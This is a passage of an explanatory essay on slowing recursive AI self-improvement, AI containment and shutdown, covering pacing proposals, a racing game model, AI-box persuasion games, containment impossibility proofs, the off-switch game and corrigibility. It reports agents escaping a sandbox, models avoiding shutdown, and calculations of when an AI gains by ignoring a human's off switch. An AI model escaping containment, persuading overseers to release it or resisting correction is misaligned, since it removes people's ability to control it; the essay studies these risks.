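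6. Extend the American lead, to give the country more time to manage the risks.
7. Keep international cooperation possible.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the sixth goal seems to contradict the rest, because extending the lead would presumably mean speeding up the research that pacing is meant to slow. Extending the lead need not speed up that research if the lead comes from having more chips, but a company could easily cite the goal as a reason to race.

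Most of the other preparations would be worth having even if RSI never came, so they involve less sacrifice than a pause. But they don't slow AI development by themselves, so someone would still have to decide when to use them.

### What people have proposed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a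 co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a later copy of the letter that pacing works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. It wrote that the world should have the option of a pause, though news reports described it as urging one. Under its conditions, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Anthropic said one laboratory could pause by itself immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

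Amodei's September essay went further and said that companies must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had sped up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved group of agents might do with more skill. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

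1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

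Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

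Anthropic also took some steps on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, and has delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. The company calls these steps experiments, so it could drop them.

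The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain. The figures for the waiting periods and the training delay come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
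| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

All four estimates are rough. The training delay gains so little time because the rest of the research carries on, and the group thinks its model somewhat understates the effect. A waiting period does more because researchers have to keep working with the older model, which slows the loop itself. But even a 90-day wait is shorter than the 16 weeks it took for METR's review of Anthropic's July models to appear. Outside evaluators who already work inside the company would probably be quicker.

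The cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to set up something more lasting.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly small. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he needs to stop. The comparison is apt if the edge is close, but it leaves out rivals, who are one of Amodei's main reasons for not stopping.

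Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. One of the deals he has in mind is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check that members complied. These limits would apply from the start, whether or not AI was doing any of the research, so they would take effect well before RSI. The treaty's drafters acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

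### Are the warnings good for business?

Many people suspect that the companies have other reasons to talk about danger. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic's June post appeared just as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed to the timing, as Anthropic had reportedly filed for the sale only days earlier.

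Outlook Business collected some of the American reactions. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of racing ahead despite warning that self-improvement could end humanity. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company wanted people to talk about an option it didn't plan to take. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already at the frontier.

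In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) is unsure that the hype theory makes sense. He wonders whether any company would choose to advertise how damaging its product can be. He has the impression that many employees who raise concerns are sincere, but he doesn't base his argument on that. Amodei responds to the theory by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

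Conitzer's point is weaker than it looks, because investors may take a warning that AI is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors did not see the announcement as a heavy sacrifice.

Amodei's proposed law also might not give Anthropic the moat against competitors that Trent describes. It would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic while smaller rivals caught up. It would protect Anthropic if the thresholds were set just above Anthropic's position and others could not reach them without safeguards that only a rich company could afford.

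Amodei's warning could be true even if Anthropic profits from it. The evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's research comes partly from METR, which took no payment for its assessment, and the Hugging Face attack happened regardless of who gains from discussing it. The commercial motive matters more in deciding who should set the pace of AI development, the question Karpf (2026) raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should police itself.

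### A game for two developers

Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Conitzer heard the same comparison at an AI safety meeting in October, where some people disputed it. He built a small mathematical game to find out when it holds.

Two players each choose whether to pursue RSI. A player that pursues it gains a benefit of 1, but each pursuit also causes expected damage *r* to each player. In one version the damage adds up, so if both pursue RSI, each suffers 2*r*. In the other, a second pursuit adds no damage, as would happen if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, no matter who starts it.

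| Damage | *r* | Both pursue RSI | Only one does | Neither does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up | 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for that player, −1/4 for the other | 0 each | Both pursue it, and both gain |
| Adds up | 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for that player, −3/4 for the other | 0 each | Both pursue it, and both lose |
| Adds up | 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for that player, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Neither pursues it |
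| Doesn't add up | 3/2 | −1/2 each | −1/2 for that player, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Both do, or neither does |

In the second row, pursuing RSI gives you 1/4 instead of 0 if the other player holds back, and −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other player goes ahead. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0.

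If the damage from each player's pursuit of RSI adds up, pursuing it always changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, so the player gains whenever *r* is below 1. But if both players pursue it, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss when *r* is above 1/2. The dilemma therefore exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players gain even if both pursue RSI, and above 1, a selfish player would refuse to pursue it even without an agreement.

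In the last row, by contrast, your best choice depends on what your rival does. If your rival holds back, you do better to hold back too, since going ahead alone gives you −1/2. If your rival goes ahead, the damage will happen anyway, so you may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable, where one candle could burn down the whole house. If your neighbour lights candles regardless, going without them won't save your belongings. Two sensible people would surely agree not to light any. He suggests that they might fail to agree only because they had always lit tiny candles safely, and kept up the habit when the shops began to sell only huge ones.

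If you think your rival will hold back with probability *q*, going ahead gives you 1 − *r* for certain, while holding back gives you −*r* × (1 − *q*) on average. Holding back is better when *q* is above 1/*r*. With *r* at 3/2, you need to be more than two-thirds sure of your rival, but with *r* at 10, anything above 10% is enough. So in this version, players who become convinced of the danger need less trust to hold back.

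Trust gets harder with more rivals. If you have four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds you need when *r* is 3/2.

The two games also need different agreements. Players who believe each other's promises have no reason to break them in the coordination game, but they do in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement there needs penalties. With *r* at 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by cheating on a rival who holds back. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be more than 1/2 if inspectors would catch it half the time, and more than 2.5 if they would catch it one time in ten.

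Conitzer acknowledges that his model is greatly simplified. His players press a button once, whereas real laboratories automate a little more each month. The players are also equally strong, suffer equally, and have no fear of falling behind. Falling behind would affect your choice because it hurts you only if you hold back, unlike a harm from the other player's RSI that you would suffer whatever you did. Suppose it lowers your payoff by an extra 1. In the third row, holding back while your rival goes ahead would then give you −5/2, which is worse than the −2 from joining in. The only case in which both players safely refuse would then become another problem of trust. Governments do fear falling behind, so this may be the most important omission.

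The players in the game also know *r*, but real people don't agree on it even roughly. At the October meeting, held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. One person could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

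Conitzer thinks they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others AI that runs robot factories, and others AI whose thinking people could no longer follow at all. A company that thinks *r* is 1/4 will go ahead whatever its rivals promise. Rivals can't agree to stop until more of them agree that the danger is large.

### How would anyone check?

Even rivals who agreed about the danger would want proof that the others had stopped. The best-known precedents come from arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. Missiles are large and have only one purpose, but Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos because the chips and electricity they need also have ordinary uses.

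A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a new model. AI research is even harder to detect, since much of it consists of writing code and running small experiments. A developer that secretly continued while everyone else stopped could take the lead, so developers would be strongly tempted to cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

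Larsen and Dean suggest that, as a first step, each company regularly disclose how it divides its computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. This costs the company less than switching chips off, because the chips still earn money. Auditors could probably verify the figures fairly soon for companies that let them in. The audits would not reveal undeclared data centres, which is why MIRI's treaty relies on tracking the chips themselves.

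Anthropic points out that the equipment and trust behind earlier verification regimes took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." If forecasts of full automation between 2027 and the early 2030s are right, countries that wait for RSI before working on verification will not have it ready in time. They would have to start while the danger still looks uncertain and an agreement still seems unnecessary.

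### How much time a few companies could buy

Without an international agreement, developers can pause only for as long as their lead over rivals lasts. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking skill. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He also hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, which is at least as long as the longest of these estimates.

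The gaps between leaders and followers could last longer than they appear to, because companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and because followers learn from leaders by training on their models' answers or stealing their methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

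Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is in chips. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same reasoning, the American laboratory could match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Security matters because a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model weights. Racing also wastes time. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

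This makes a moderate slowdown look much less damaging than people who fear losing to China usually assume. But it would only slow American companies to China's pace, and China would still be making progress. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover. If he is right, the United States can gain some time by slowing down alone, but it would need China's agreement to gain enough.

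## Could a highly capable system be contained?

If people don't slow AI down before recursive self-improvement, they may have to rely on containment, which means limiting what a running system can reach. If containment worked, people could survive starting their response late. A response that takes 22 weeks is too slow for a 10-week window, but a system that can't reach anything important could be kept isolated for 22 weeks or longer while people decided what to do with it.

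Researchers debated containment, often called "boxing", long before any AI system was capable enough to need it. They were mostly thinking of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, because an intelligence explosion might produce one.

### A simulated world with no way out

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers described one of the most thorough forms of containment. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about the talk, he thought AI would most likely come from simulated evolution in a virtual world that people create and monitor. The AI would stay in that world and could give rise to far more intelligent systems there, so that a whole intelligence explosion happened inside the simulation. There would be "no red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people leave their simulated world. Chalmers considered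 this both the most likely and the safest route to superintelligence.

By 2010 Chalmers was less hopeful about containment. People learn nothing from a simulation unless they observe it, and whatever they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that knew about its observers could work out what would persuade them to release it. He therefore thought people would have to keep information from getting in as well as out. They couldn't talk to the system or let it read human writing, and they would have to hide any sign that someone had designed its world. He concluded that even then, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

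Chalmers still recommended starting in virtual worlds, because people could probably study weaker systems there for a while without losing control of them. The computers running the simulation would also limit how far an intelligence explosion inside it could go. If he is right, containment works best on systems that are not yet superintelligent, so anyone relying on it should have it in place well before recursive self-improvement begins.

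### Can people keep the door shut?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle" AI, which affects the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely, but could still be dangerous. For example, it could persuade the people who read its answers to give it more freedom.

In 2002, Yudkowsky used a role-playing game to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. He played a superhuman AI, and the other player, the gatekeeper, decided whether to let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky ran the game twice that year and promised to pay the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. He later played three more games for much higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

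The players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky's reason is that readers would decide they themselves would have resisted. But the secrecy means nobody else can judge how he won, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games are a reason to doubt people who feel sure that nothing could change their minds, since some gatekeepers felt that way and then changed theirs. But five games are too few to show how often a real gatekeeper would give in, and these gatekeepers weren't guarding anything dangerous. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game, the AI's player also decides the result of any test of the AI, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer has to accept that it works. Other rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it, so getting the gatekeeper to accept a dangerous blueprint doesn't count.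 A superintelligence might also be much more persuasive than a human player like Yudkowsky.

He suggested a version in which the AI has to convince a committee. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of giving in to a request, the share of the five games that Yudkowsky won. If five members decide independently and all of them have to agree, the chance of release is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. But if the AI asks once a month for a year, with the same chance each time, its chance of getting out is over 60%. Real decisions wouldn't be independent, since committee members influence one another and someone who has refused once may find it easier to refuse again. Still, the committee would have to refuse every request, because it couldn't reverse a release.

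### Safe or useful

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that confining an AI wouldn't solve the problem even if its gatekeeper never let it out. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book, they accept that people could stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in concrete. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless". Developers want AI to produce new medicines and technology, which would affect the world.

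Suppose the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. If she helps build things that it designed and no human could have, she will carry out many steps she doesn't understand. The AI can then act in the world through her, even if it never tries to persuade her of anything.

One player's account of the AI box game illustrates how a system could gain power without being released. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game lasting 2 hours and 20 minutes, in which the gatekeeper stalled like a bureaucrat and never let the AI out. During the game, however, the gatekeeper gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 leading American hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones. The AI lost under the game's rules, but by then it could watch a large part of the population.

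A narrower channel would help a little. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has suggested limiting a boxed AI to yes-or-no answers. Five such answers can pick out one of 32 symbols, enough for a letter, so a 3,000-character page would take about 15,000 answers. That would slow the AI down and give people time to think about each question. But if they assembled the answers into a design for a machine, they would still have to find out whether the machine was safe.

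A contained AI could be quite useful without anyone having to trust it if it answered only questions whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far in thinking that people lose the safety of containment as soon as they use the AI's output.

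Much of the work people want from AI is hard to check. Doctors have no simple way to find out what a new drug does over twenty years, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a new AI system is safe. Checking also takes time. If a contained system does the work of 1,000 people and each reviewer can check the work of 10, the developer needs 100 reviewers. With only 20, it can check a fifth of what the system produces, and it will be tempted to use the rest unchecked.

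### What mathematics rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect containment is impossible in principle. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for some programs, such as one that prints a single word and stops, or one that counts upwards without limit. But a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it will stop can be as hard as settling the conjecture. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single method gives the right answer for every program.

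Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would provide such a method:

1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that can't affect the outside world. You want to know whether it ever stops.
3. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that first runs *T* and then, once *T* has stopped, does something harmful.
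4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm causes harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful part.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker reports harm, *T* stops, and if it reports no harm, *T* runs forever.
6. This works for every *T*, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

To extend the argument from the checker to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. They call it containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. The second condition matters because never letting the machine act would prevent all harm. The theorem expresses the dilemma between safety and usefulness mathematically, by ruling out a container that stops every harmful action and never stops a harmless one.

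News reports often made the result sound more sweeping than it was. So did a press release from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

### What mathematics leaves open

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge object that the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every program, while an engineer has to deal with one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict.

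An example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard prediction is also supports CSER's point. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had yet proved which program with five internal states was the busy beaver. An online group settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can answer a particular case of a question that has no general solution, but this proof came 35 years after the winning program was discovered, and that program is tiny compared with any AI model.

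Alfonseca and colleagues expected this objection, so they assume that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to work on for reasons, and their behavior is not unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that restricted systems would not help with problems like epidemics and poverty, which require an AI that takes in the state of the whole world. That may be true, but it is a judgment about engineering, not part of the proof.

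A developer can also refuse to run anything it can't verify. For example, a checker could simulate a program for a million steps and approve it only if it finishes in that time without doing harm. If the simulation is accurate, the checker never approves a harmful program. But it also rejects every harmless program that needs more than a million steps. The theorem allows a checker like this because it rules out only one that is right about every program.

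*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building AI from parts that engineers have proved safe, and combining them only in ways that keep the whole safe. It notes that a single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of simple calculations. In principle, someone could check the output for every possible input. But a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly 10³⁰¹. That is too many to check, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

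A less demanding way to contain a system is to judge each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless one. This requires an exact definition of harm, which is the hardest part. The method also becomes less reliable when developers run the model in a loop, as they do with agents. The loop might never end, and a test that judges one output at a time can miss harm that many outputs cause together. Limiting the number of steps guarantees that the agent stops, but it could still do harm before then.

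Some people remain pessimistic even about approximate safety. Pearson (2016), writing for *Motherboard* about an early version of the theorem, asked Alfonseca whether tests could establish safety with some degree of certainty. Alfonseca doubted that anyone could make sure a superintelligence would never cause harm. The published paper gives slightly more reason for hope, saying that approximate methods might get the error rate very low, though never to zero. Haider argues that complete control is unattainable, but defines it as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. Containment requires less than that, since guards can hold prisoners without predicting everything they do.

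The theorem is therefore a weak reason to give up on containment. A much stronger, practical reason for worry, which CSER also accepts, is that real AI programs can be so complex that nobody foresees what they will do, whether or not a proof is possible in principle. No one knows how to prove that today's models are safe.

### How companies treat their models now

Almost everyone in the boxing debate assumed that developers would at least try to isolate a powerful AI, an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares now call "quaint".

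| What the boxing debate assumed | What companies do |
|---|---|
| The AI knows as little as possible about people | Train language models on enormous amounts of human writing |
| It talks to a few careful gatekeepers | Sell it to the public and connect it to customers' email, photos and calendars |
| It can only answer questions | Let agents run code, use the internet and give work to other agents |
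| People build the box | Have AI write much of their software and review changes to it |
| There is one AI in one place | Run many copies at once, and in some cases publish the weights |

The first row is the hardest to change. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that had read human texts could easily model human psychology, and language models learn from human texts. A developer can cut such a model off from the world, but it will already have learned a great deal about the people outside.

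Companies give models access to their systems because it saves a lot of work. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought that work would have taken a person four years. An isolated model could not have done either job without someone passing information to and from it.

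Developers isolate models for some tests, but in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents, which were nowhere near superintelligent, reached the internet from a setting that was supposed to prevent it. The incident is better evidence that companies build flawed containment than that careful containment would fail, but a plan that relies on containment has to work with what companies actually build.

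Yudkowsky and Soares add that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless company would end up controlling the future. Isolation, like a slowdown, would therefore need a rule that binds every leading developer.

### What isolation would require

A developer that wanted to isolate its AI once it crossed the threshold would have to prepare well in advance. Research AI uses many chips, so the developer would need a large data centre with no outside connections that already held all the data and software the system needs. The developer would also have to trust the software that runs the data centre. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so if other developers work the same way, people might have to check or rewrite a lot of code written by the system they were trying to confine, or by its predecessors.

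The company would also have to manage without the system. If its engineers could no longer do their jobs without the model and its customers had built their businesses on it, isolating it might be as disruptive as a long power cut. Keeping an older, weaker model in service for everyday work would reduce the damage. So would regularly having staff work for a week without the newest model to find out what stops working.

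A developer that isolated a system in a data centre would have to decide whether to let it keep improving itself. If self-improvement continued inside the data centre, as Chalmers imagined, the system would become more capable while the containment measures stayed the same. Barring the system from working on its successor would be much safer, because people would have to contain only a system of roughly fixed ability. It would also mean giving up RSI for as long as the isolation lasted.

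The greatest difficulty is timing, because isolation can't undo what a system did while it was connected, such as writing code or copying itself. A developer would therefore have to isolate each new model as soon as its training began, and connect it gradually as tests gave people reason to trust it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step in this direction, but it only delays using a new model for capabilities research and doesn't otherwise isolate the model.

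A rule that covered only the leading developers would not be enough for long. If downloadable models stay only a few months behind the best public ones, then soon after a leading developer contained a public model, anyone with enough chips could run a similar one without containment.

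## Could a highly capable system be shut down?

If containment fails, people can still try to shut the system down. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers "We can always unplug it!", according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's website. In 1951, Alan Turing similarly spoke of keeping machines subordinate by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

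Whether a highly capable system could be shut down depends on whether it would resist, whether people could physically do it, and whether they would choose to. A system that doesn't resist might still be running in too many places for anyone to find them all, and a government with a reliable way to shut a system down might not dare to use it.

### Would the system have a reason to resist?

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a machine that fetches coffee ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"). The reasoning applies to most other goals, because a machine can rarely achieve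 anything while it is off.

A common reply, made in a Human Progress article on AI and self-preservation, is that people want to survive because natural selection made them that way, and nobody breeds AI like that. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that machines must share human instincts, but Omohundro's argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) relies on a system's goals, and it holds only for some of them. A program that has to answer one question by noon gains nothing from running after noon. Omohundro also says tendencies like self-preservation will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent them.

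The philosopher David Thorstad raises a stronger objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which is that a system may have several goals, and staying on can help with one while hurting another. An AI that wants to finish a report and to respect its users' wishes has a reason to stop when they ask it to. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an AI that expected to cause one might prefer to stop. Omohundro's argument therefore needs a further assumption about what the system wants and how strongly.

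Some researchers have tried to avoid that assumption by counting possible goals. If a system can reach ten outcomes, only one of which involves being off, and training has left it with random preferences among them, the chance that it likes being off best is 10%. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a more careful result of this kind, assuming that every goal consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. Thorstad thinks this assumption is implausible, because an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most possible goals would favour is little evidence of the goals a particular system has.

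These arguments show that a developer can't assume a system will accept shutdown just because nobody programmed it to resist, though Thorstad is right that they don't show resistance is likely. In tests, some current models have avoided shutdown, although clearer instructions removed most or all of this behaviour.

### The off-switch game

One way to make an AI accept shutdown is to make it unsure what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this idea with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

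1. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the human. Acting without asking is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. But if the robot lets the human decide, and the human knows the action's value and chooses rationally, the robot gets +1 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, for an average of ½. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

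The advantage of letting a human decide shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good. If the robot is 95% sure, acting without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while letting a rational human decide is worth 0.95. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking.

The advantage can disappear if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

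| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting without asking | Value of letting the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.85 |

In the last row, the robot does better by ignoring the human. In general, if the robot's confidence is *p* and the human's error rate is *e*, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. A robot that leans towards acting will therefore defer only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. In other words, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot expects its action to be bad. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler assumption, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.)

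A robot should sometimes ignore a human who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is that an overconfident robot will ignore a human when it should defer. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad action -1 and switching off 0. If the robot is 99% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time, it will calculate that acting is worth 0.98 on average and that deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.89. Acting is actually worth 0.2 and deferring 0.5.

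Recursive self-improvement would probably weaken a system's reasons to accept human correction. A more capable system would have better grounds for confidence in its plans, and people would find those plans harder to judge. Based on a comparison of error rates, a system that is 80% sure of its plan has reason to defer to a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, but a system that is 99% sure does not.

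Developers can't fix this just by making the system less sure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. If the robot has other ways to learn what people want, it could also disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the human and the AI know different things. An AI that knows something the human doesn't may have a reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

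A larger limitation is that the game assumes the robot wants what is best for the human, whereas people would most need the switch for a system that doesn't.

### Systems that accept correction

Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea. A corrigible system should:

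1. tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The last condition matters most for recursive self-improvement, because every new generation has to be corrigible too. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing corrigibility on to the next, the chance that it survived ten generations would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

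An early proposal was to reward the AI for being shut down. Suppose an AI expects 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses the shutdown button, so it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If its designers add a bonus of 6 points for shutdown, both outcomes are worth 10 and it has no reason to interfere. With a bonus of 8, shutdown is worth 12, and the AI has a reason to press the button itself or trick someone into pressing it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a good switch has to avoid both problems, and that the AI should also want to keep the switch working. But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to make even a small effort to repair it or build one into its successor.

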